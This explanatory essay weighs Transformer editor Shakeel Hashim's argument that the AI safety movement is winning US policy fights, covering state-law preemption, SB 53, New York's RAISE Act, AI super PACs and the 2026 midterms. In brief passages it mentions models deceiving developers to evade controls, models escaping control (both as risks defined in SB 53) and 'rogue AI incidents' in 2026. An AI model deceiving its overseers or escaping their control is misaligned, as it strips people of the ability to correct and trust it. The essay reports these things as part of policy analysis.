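# Transformer's Case That the AI Safety Movement Still Wins Policy Fights

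## What does Transformer argue, and what is it answering?

Transformer is an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence. Shakeel Hashim, who used to work at *The Economist*, edits it from London. Its main product is a weekly briefing for people who make or follow AI policy, which usually opens with a short opinion from Hashim on the week's biggest story. Since October 2025 he has used that space, and some separate articles, to argue that the AI safety movement is in a stronger political position than its opponents and some of its allies think. The movement is a loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups and donors who worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Critics call them "doomers". Their main opponents are the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly and governments to write few or no AI-specific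 rules.

No single article sets out the case. Hashim assembled it piece by piece while reacting to events, and he started from the opposite conclusion. On 30 June 2025 he posted on Twitter that the "AI safety ecosystem" should reckon harder with how it "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than a day later it won one, when a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws collapsed. "Oops," he wrote that Friday in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

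### Who is keeping score

Hashim has worked in the movement he is assessing. He was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the philanthropic movement from which much of AI safety's money and staff have come, and he advised many AI safety organisations on communications. He disclosed these ties when he opened Transformer to the public, and added that "the potential for bias is there". Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names his main funder as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a great deal of AI safety research and advocacy. The publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that also places reporters in other newsrooms. Tarbell's 2024 donors included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for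 AI Journalism*.

OpenAI has objected to this money. According to a Semafor report relayed by Roush (2025), it complained privately to NBC News that the author of a story mentioning the Future of Life Institute was a Tarbell fellow, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied to such criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that the centre "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". Transformer gives a similar assurance about its own stories.

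The ties give more reason to question Hashim's judgement than his facts. Anyone can check whether a bill passed, but whether that was a victory for the movement is a matter of opinion, and a donor to AI advocacy would presumably like to read that the advocacy works. Still, Hashim began by telling the movement that it always lost, and that July he played down its first big win. Someone who simply wanted to promote the movement would be unlikely to do either.

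A better reason to treat his verdicts with care is that they tend to come with advice. In October 2025, in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, he tried to talk safety advocates out of a bargain that would have given up many state laws, telling them that they were negotiating "from a position of strength". His argument depended on that claim, because a quick bargain might have been sensible if they had been weak.

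### The story of a defeat

The account Hashim is answering starts with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans against catastrophic harm, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were being used for something risky. It was the AI safety movement's most ambitious American bill, and it failed in a state that Democrats governed.

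Washington then turned hostile. On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to disclose their internal safety testing. In February 2025 his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that Hashim recalled in Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. It must have stung more because the summits had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit.

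In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic, and many people expected a big step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever humans can do. GPT-5 posted record benchmark scores, but users ran into bugs and tight usage limits, and OpenAI abruptly cut off its older models before reversing the decision. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that, for many people, the new model felt like a step backward in daily use.

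David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI czar, concluded that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He thought the world might be in the "best case scenario for AI", because the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and predictions of mass job loss looked as overhyped as AGI itself. The clustering mattered to him because in one well-known doom scenario, a leading model improves itself and leaves every rival behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, added that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

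### Wrong, or merely out of favour?

This account combines two claims: that the movement's forecasts failed and that it lost political influence. Neither implies the other, because political influence doesn't depend only on being right. Sacks's post is about forecasts, while the veto and Vance's speech are evidence about influence, not about how fast AI was improving.

There is a causal link, though, and it worried Hashim at the time. In Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, he predicted that policymakers would come to believe AI progress was slowing and see less urgency in preparing for powerful AI. He thought that belief was mistaken. He argued that GPT-5 was a refinement to which OpenAI had given a grand name, and that nobody should have expected a leap from a model not much bigger than its predecessors. He also cited the evaluation group METR, which tracks the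 length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. GPT-5 was on the existing exponential curve. The same newsletter included a caution from METR, whose researchers had found that code that passed automatic checks was often unusable without further work, so the curve may have overstated the models' abilities.

Events since then have gone against Sacks. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose cyberattack capabilities Hashim credits with changing minds in the White House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that by September Anthropic reported that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work. These developments show that GPT-5 did not mark the end of rapid progress, though they don't establish the movement's central forecast, that such systems could escape human control with catastrophic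 results.

People in the movement responded to the setback in conversations that *MIT Technology Review* published in late 2025. The magazine had interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Most said that over the year they had come to expect dangerous systems to arrive slightly later, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish was glad of it: "Thank God we have more time." They didn't think the delay weakened their case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the bigger story was how far estimates had shrunk since ChatGPT, from many decades to somewhere between a few years and 20. She thought even 30 years would be soon enough to justify a lot of work.

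They were gloomier about influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast "AI 2027", said that "AI policy seems to be getting worse". The interviewees could name gains, including California's new safety law SB 53 and the start of the EU's AI Act, but they worried that Washington's reaction to GPT-5 had put those gains at risk. Hashim had called the movement's position "much stronger than it seems" only a couple of months earlier, so he was contradicting people on his own side as well as Sacks. The interviews can't show who was right, because they record the morale of the movement's best-known figures rather than lawmakers' willingness to listen to them.

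### The mood changes

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and his resignation went viral. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the question of whether to slow down frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) dominated American tech policy that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development. OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", then signed an accord on model safety with the leading AI executives on 29 September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

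Hashim and his co-authors cited two startling polls from those weeks. In one, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and in the other, 60% of the electorate believed that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. It is unclear how much of this concern was new, since a year earlier Transformer had reported a poll in which 77% of Californians wanted the government to require safety tests of AI systems. Coxon's resignation plainly drew attention to a worry that people had mostly voiced when pollsters asked about it, and made it the main issue of the month. That attention may have lasted into the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily. But that result doesn't separate voters angry about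 a data center's effect on electricity bills from those afraid of extinction.

Some critics of the AI companies did not accept the movement's view either. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The media scholar David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thought the insiders were sincere but saw no reason to believe them. He attributed their conviction partly to their shared subculture, the Rationalist community, to which he says practically all of AI safety belongs. Critics like these may well want tough rules for AI companies. They could side with the movement in a vote while rejecting its reasons, which makes it harder to say whose victory a given vote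 was.

### Six verdicts

Several of Hashim's verdicts concern preemption, Congress's power to override state laws with a federal law on the same subject. A preemption clause can replace state rules with a federal one, or it can bar states from regulating and set no federal rule. The difference is large for frontier AI because Congress has passed no general safety law for it and states have begun to write their own. It can also be hard to know in advance which state laws a clause would override. Many proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* reports very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means.

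After a second attempt at preemption failed in December 2025, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* was almost triumphant. The most recent article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), assesses proposals now before Congress.

| Date | Verdict | Where |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The movement "keeps losing" major policy fights | Twitter post, quoted in Transformer |
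| July 2025 | A win, though less significant than it looks | Transformer |
| October 2025 | The safety position is "much stronger than it seems" | Transformer |
| December 2025 | The position of groups wanting regulation "has never been stronger" | Transformer |
| June 2026 | Whether to regulate the most powerful models is "no longer a question" | Transformer |
| December 2026 | Two new federal bills are the strongest to date | Hashim and colleagues |

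These verdicts seem to get steadily more favourable, but each is about something different, so they could all improve without the AI safety movement itself making progress. In June 2025 Hashim was talking about AI safety organisations. By December the subject was everyone who wanted AI regulated, including child-safety groups, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. The June 2026 verdict concerns what the government had come to accept, and the latest concerns the text of bills that have not yet passed.

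Hashim has also voiced doubts. In the same week of June 2026 that he declared the question of regulation closed, he wrote in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that the federal level "has thus far yielded no wins". The two statements are compatible if the first is about opinion in Washington and the second about legislation, but the first alone gives a rosier picture. He also questioned the hope that popular anger at AI would spread concern about extinction, writing in *AI populism's safety problem* that the foundations of a lasting coalition "look shaky". In October 2026 he was more optimistic about funding. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that AI investors had set up to discourage regulation, reported no new donations for the quarter, and Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety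 PACs gain ground* that the safety side's committees had become the major funding force.

By November he was arguing with a different group of pessimists, people in AI safety who had given up on policy. They believed AI would soon be training its own successors, perhaps by the following summer, and that policy would arrive too late. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called giving up defeatist and premature.

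### Three tests for a win

The fair way to judge whether safety groups got what they wanted is to compare the outcome with what they asked for beforehand, since advocates will praise a weak law once it is the only one on offer. Hashim applied something like this test in July 2025, when he called the moratorium's defeat a victory for "anti-tech groups" and bet that a ban covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed.

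Whether the movement helped cause a policy outcome depends on what would have happened without it, which is always partly guesswork. Hashim himself attributes Trump's change of course in June 2026 mostly to what the models could do. Both may have contributed, with a frightening model providing the motive and the movement having a policy ready for officials to adopt, but showing this would require evidence of who proposed what and when.

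A rule constrains an AI developer if the company must do something it would otherwise have skipped and faces consequences if it refuses. Voluntary schemes meet this test only if companies face real pressure to join, and a bill still in committee does not meet it. The defeat of a preemption proposal is harder to classify. Safety groups may have wanted exactly that outcome and been largely responsible for it, yet it may require nothing of any AI company until a state passes a law and enforces it.

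## Who won the fights over blocking state AI laws?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Putting this moratorium in a budget bill made it easier to pass, because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for big technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it.

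IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that four Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. If every Democrat also voted against it, those four votes would be just enough to remove it, 51 to 49. If Blackburn changed sides, the vote would be tied and the amendment to remove the moratorium would fail.

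### How the moratorium fell

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn made a deal with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and spare state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn had a local reason to care about voices, since Tennessee, the home of country music, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers from AI impersonation. She also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer. PYMNTS quoted her as saying she was "pleased" with the exemption.

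But the exemption protected such laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against AI voice cloning falls more heavily on AI than on anything else, more or less by design. LawAI, a legal think tank, published an analysis that night concluding that the text would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn had bargained for. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same objection on Monday. R Street, which supported the deal, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the exemption only named a few more examples of the generally applicable laws that the moratorium already left alone.

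On Monday advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, while populist conservatives lobbied Blackburn. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said he phoned her. He saw the moratorium as a threat to states' rights, according to TIME's *Senators reject 10-year ban on state-level AI regulation*. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, had attacked the moratorium on Bannon's podcast as an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", and he also said he had texted Trump, AP reported. By late Monday Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and signed on to an amendment deleting the moratorium. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment too. It passed 99–1 early on Tuesday.

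The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Senators who could have accepted the moratorium had no reason to defend it once it was certain to fail. The result may have depended on one person a day earlier.

AI safety groups wanted the moratorium removed, and it was. Hashim gave them a lot of the credit, writing that without LawAI and the advocacy groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, Blackburn "may not have changed her mind". That seems fair, although judging by EPIC's statement, she might have heard the objection anyway, and nobody can separate the effect of a legal memo from that of a call from Bannon.

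### Would a narrower ban have passed?

Hashim credited "anti-tech groups" because Blackburn had been ready to accept the moratorium as long as it spared the laws she cared about. For the same reason, he bet that a ban covering only extreme-risk laws would have passed.

Most of what the opponents said in public supports him. The Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation relied largely on issues other than frontier safety. Its white paper, *Federal Preemption of AI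 Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), examined five kinds of state law at risk, including laws on consumer protection, children's online safety and government use of AI. Only one of the five, on transparency and accountability for companies that develop or deploy AI, comes close to frontier safety.

The states' rights objection weakens Hashim's bet because it applies to any moratorium, however narrow. Bannon and the Republican governors could have raised it just as strongly against a ban on extreme-risk laws, and even with Blackburn satisfied, one more Republican defection would have defeated the measure. It is also doubtful that the industry would have sought a narrow ban, since in June 2025 there was hardly any state law on extreme risks to block. SB 1047 was dead, and New York's governor had not signed the RAISE Act. Hashim is probably right that a narrow ban would have faced a much smaller coalition,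 but whether it would have passed is a guess.

### The second defeat and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*, Trump endorsed the idea on a Tuesday, reportedly hours after meeting Nathan Leamer, whose lobbying group Build American AI is tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. The next day Transformer published a leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, immediately began using it as a threat to make Congress act.

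This time preemption needed 60 Senate votes, including some from Democrats, but Senate Democrats opposed it. The Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee and the Republican governors of Florida, Utah and Arkansas also opposed it. On 2 December Scalise gave up, conceding that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption.

Hashim thought this defeat might hurt the industry more than the first. In Transformer he argued that preemption's supporters had twice opened by demanding a block on state laws without offering a meaningful federal standard in return, and had twice united everyone against them. They would have to offer far more next time, and Leamer was already endorsing a framework that would have seemed too broad six months earlier. The industry had also lost five months, during which AI became less popular. It had used up political capital too, because Trump had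 backed a losing cause soon after Leamer's visit and would "doubtless be wary" of such advice in future.

That last prediction turned out to be wrong. On 11 December Trump signed the executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too onerous. States with those laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules.

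A president can't cancel a state law by order; that takes Congress or a court, and Hashim had called the draft "legally shaky". The White House produced a framework for Congress, and by April 2026 Cantwell had signalled she was open to it, but Congress had not enacted it by December. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), California and New York still had disclosure rules in November 2026, and some Democrats wanted to make them national. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harms to minors, borrowing their approach from a consumer-protection case against Meta. The order has kept pressure on the states, but it hasn't given the industry the uniform national rule it wanted from Congress.

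### Should safety groups have made a deal?

Between the two defeats, in October 2025, people in AI policy argued about whether the movement should bargain. Dean Ball, who had recently left the Trump administration, published a draft bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. The bill would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they evaluate and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. It would also require makers of widely used language models to publish how they intend those models to behave, and what they change for children. In return, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. This ban would expire after three years, while the federal requirements would be permanent.

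In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht urged the movement to pursue a trade of this kind, though he thought it would need to include more than Ball offered, such as fairly hands-off testing of models before release. He accepted that safety advocates were gaining on the accelerationists, but worried that both camps would soon become marginal. As AI entered people's lives, he argued, they would care about its effects on their jobs and children, and politicians would follow them. Unions and child-safety groups had united easily against a moratorium that threatened all their plans, but it would be much harder to get a union worried about layoffs to fight for model testing. He also expected the clauses on frontier models to be among the first cut when a bill needed trimming.

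Leicht expected Leading the Future to make this worse. With $100 million, the super PAC could call congressional offices, remind them what the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had done in earlier elections, and list groups to avoid. He thought few politicians would dare shun child-safety campaigners, but frontier safety was obscure enough that many offices would stop taking calls from groups working on it. The movement's own allies might then see it as a liability. Safety donors could spend money in response, but he thought they could never match the industry's spending or reach.

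Hashim called the deal "a terrible idea". In Transformer, he argued that Fairshake's power was arguably mostly marketing, with weak evidence that it had swung elections. He also didn't see how broad preemption could get 60 votes, since Democrats would demand exemptions and each exemption would lose Republicans. He agreed with Leicht that frontier safety was about to be crowded out, but concluded that the movement would therefore badly need its allies, and that betraying them would make future coalitions much harder to build. He proposed a smaller trade in which Congress would pass federal transparency rules, formally authorise CAISI (the government's AI testing body) and perhaps require testing, while preempting state laws only on those subjects.

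The movement's allies would have given up nothing in this trade. It also offered the industry little, because much of companies' fear was about the many state laws on other issues. Congress has passed neither version, so the argument about 60 votes is still unsettled, but the forecasts about money and voters were tested.

### The super PACs

A month after calling the threat from tech money overstated, Hashim wrote that it "could well change people's votes". Leading the Future had just named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for a safe Democratic seat in Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* had presented his campaign, and that of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, as a test of whether championing AI safety would get a candidate crushed by tech money or bring in valuable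 support. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day.

Bores lost the June primary. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a pro-safety network with heavy backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but got another supporter of regulation in his place. The race still gives Leicht's argument some support, because safety donors outspent the industry nearly two to one and couldn't protect one of their best-known champions. Wiener won his seat in November with Public First's help.

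By then Leading the Future was struggling. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff, which Hashim and Irwin note was reportedly fuelled in part by Transformer's own reporting. An aide to another major donor, Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving. The super PAC put most of its general-election money into safe seats, and $200,000 of its late spending went to a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorted the November results by who was paying:

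| Network | Main backers | Record in the November 2026 general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

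Gage puts the last figure at eleven, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

Leicht was wrong about the amount of money. By Gage's figures, the industry's side spent $27.9 million over the whole cycle and its opponents spent $44.4 million. Leicht's prediction that congressional offices would shut safety groups out is harder to check, since it concerns private conversations. But Irwin and colleagues describe a group of Democrats who have adopted the safety lobby's demands, including independent audits of frontier models, which would be odd if offices had shut those groups out.

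Hashim wrote the day after the vote that "safety PACs won big". That depends on which groups count as safety PACs. Transformer's campaign-finance tracker lists Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as "pro-safety", but Gage calls them populists, who think the problem is who controls AI and want to make the industry's money politically toxic. Without them, the safety side's record is split along party lines. Most of the candidates they opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Hashim's earlier point about Fairshake also applies here, since backing winning candidates is weak evidence that a PAC caused their wins.

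### What voters cared about

Polls from the autumn of 2026 differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters, in large part because they used different questions. In September AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues, as Hashim and colleagues reported. In October fewer than 0.5% of voters told a *New York Times*/Siena poll that AI or data centers mattered most to their vote, and 3% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was the country's most important problem. Yet in NBC's exit poll 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The first three polls measured what people considered most important, while the exit poll let them call any number of things major. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that even more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which had an incentive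 to claim a victory, yet they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

Campaigns acted as if AI moved votes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Was this the AI election?* that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. But Democrats' guidance for key races focused on attacking Republicans over tax breaks for data centers. The clearest results on election night were local, with voters opposing data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

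Before the election, industry-backed groups accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for wins they would not have caused. Hashim and his co-authors placed the truth "somewhere in between". They thought no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI, but that AI fed into worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, and that a small bloc of intense voters can matter. The industry's complaint looks mostly right about November but is much less convincing about July 2025, when safety groups did identifiable work on a vote that was close until the last day.

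### A junior partner

Leicht's most important forecast was that bigger causes would push frontier safety aside, and by April 2026 Hashim was close to agreeing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed banning new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and hold down utility prices. Hashim thought the bill was badly made and took its sponsors' presentation of it as a warning, because while Sanders talked about extinction at length, Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" for things like deepfakes and electricity costs. An adviser to Sanders had accused the safety movement of "coziness around AI development", and the movement's advocates had ended up opposing progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California. Hashim concluded that safety was "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, and quoted Leicht on the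 larger lobbies of environmental and labour groups. He still thought populism might be the movement's only way to be heard.

The rogue AI incidents and resignations of that summer and autumn then put frontier safety itself on the front pages, which neither man had expected. Leicht had written that neither warning shots nor movement-building would be enough to raise its profile, and Hashim had agreed that other concerns would probably overshadow it. Some of the populist left also took up the issue. In October Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive who went on to win his Senate race in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI because "we may get to a point at which we cannot act".

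The new Democratic majority will have to decide which AI policy it wants. Irwin and colleagues describe progressives who favour moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions, others who would begin with disclosure rules, and the group close to the safety lobby. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a strong frontier AI law with only narrow preemption in the first months of 2027. The movement's allies only had to agree on what to block in both preemption fights, but passing this law would require them to vote for a particular set of rules, which Leicht doubted they would do.

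## How much do SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice require?

Blocking preemption left the states free to regulate frontier AI, but how much that helps depends on the laws they pass. By the end of 2025, California's governor had signed SB 53, New York's had signed the RAISE Act, and the European Union had published a voluntary Code of Practice for companies covered by its AI Act. All three rely on a document, usually called a safety framework, in which the developer explains how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Most leading developers were already publishing frameworks, so the rules matter mainly for a company that would otherwise write a poor one or ignore its own.

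### What the rules say

SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including when they would consider a model dangerous, what safeguards they would then apply, and how they use outside evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and the law's fines don't apply to them.

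A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition leaves out harms that build up one person at a time, which are the ones most voters have heard of.

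Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but almost nothing counts as one until somebody has been hurt. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | EU Code and AI Act |
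|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500m revenue | 10^26 operations and $100m spent on training compute | Same as SB 53 | 10^25 operations |
| Harm covered | More than 50 casualties or over $1bn damage | At least 100 casualties or $1bn damage | Same as SB 53 | "Systemic risks", with no casualty figure |
| Ban on dangerous releases | No | Yes | No | Only above a risk limit the developer sets |
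| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m for repeats | $1m, then $3m for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | Due 90 days after signing; replaced in March 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

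### What California gave up

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls it ironic that their recommendations mostly mirrored the bill he had just vetoed. The main omission was liability. SB 1047 would have made large companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, but SB 53, which drew on the report, does not. The law firm ZwillGen lists other SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

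Legislators then narrowed SB 53 before passing it. An early version required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement weeks before the final vote and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more late cuts: the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm.

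Companies lobbied throughout, mostly in private. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat any developer that had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency as complying with California's rules. According to Transformer, the policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. In Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*, Hashim called it "hardly burdensome" but also saw it as evidence that safety advocates "can get things done" when it matters. He has a better case here than in the moratorium fight, because two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, were among the bill's official sponsors. They got their law, but without much of what they had asked for. Even a sympathetic specialist like Hashim missed one of the cuts, and the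 same newsletter listed contractors among the people SB 53 protects after they had been removed.

### New York's law, before and after

The RAISE Act had more ambitious provisions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required "appropriate safeguards" and barred developers from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would have had to report the theft of a model or the failure of important safety controls even if no one had been hurt, as long as the incident was evidence of increased risk. They would also have had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

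The RAISE Act's threshold depended on spending, so it could cover a company with a powerful model and no sales. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's start-up. But the bill was weaker than SB 53 on some points. The LessWrong post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* pointed to its higher casualty threshold and doubted whether it would apply to anything.

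Industry groups opposed the RAISE Act. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that two trade associations called for a veto within days of its passage. Even Anthropic, which later funded Bores's defenders, had reservations. Its co-founder Jack Clark thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear and saw a risk to smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent $100 million on training. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year, and its Google ads against the act appeared more than six million times.

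In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's, almost word for word. Lapowsky broke the story for Transformer in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had seen the draft. Hochul's draft removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. One of the sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

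That week Leading the Future had begun running an ad attacking both Bores and his bill. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one source told Lapowsky. Hochul's office replied that donations don't affect her decisions, and Bores had recently hosted a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. The sources also said that her draft went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had wanted. Industry pressure plausibly explains the rewrite, but the evidence is mostly timing and an anonymous critic's guess.

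The passed bill had a clause on "distillation", the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, but it might still have missed a company that reached the frontier cheaply by copying. Under the bill's definitions, a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. That weakens another of the sources' complaints, that dropping the clause "let China off the hook", meaning DeepSeek.

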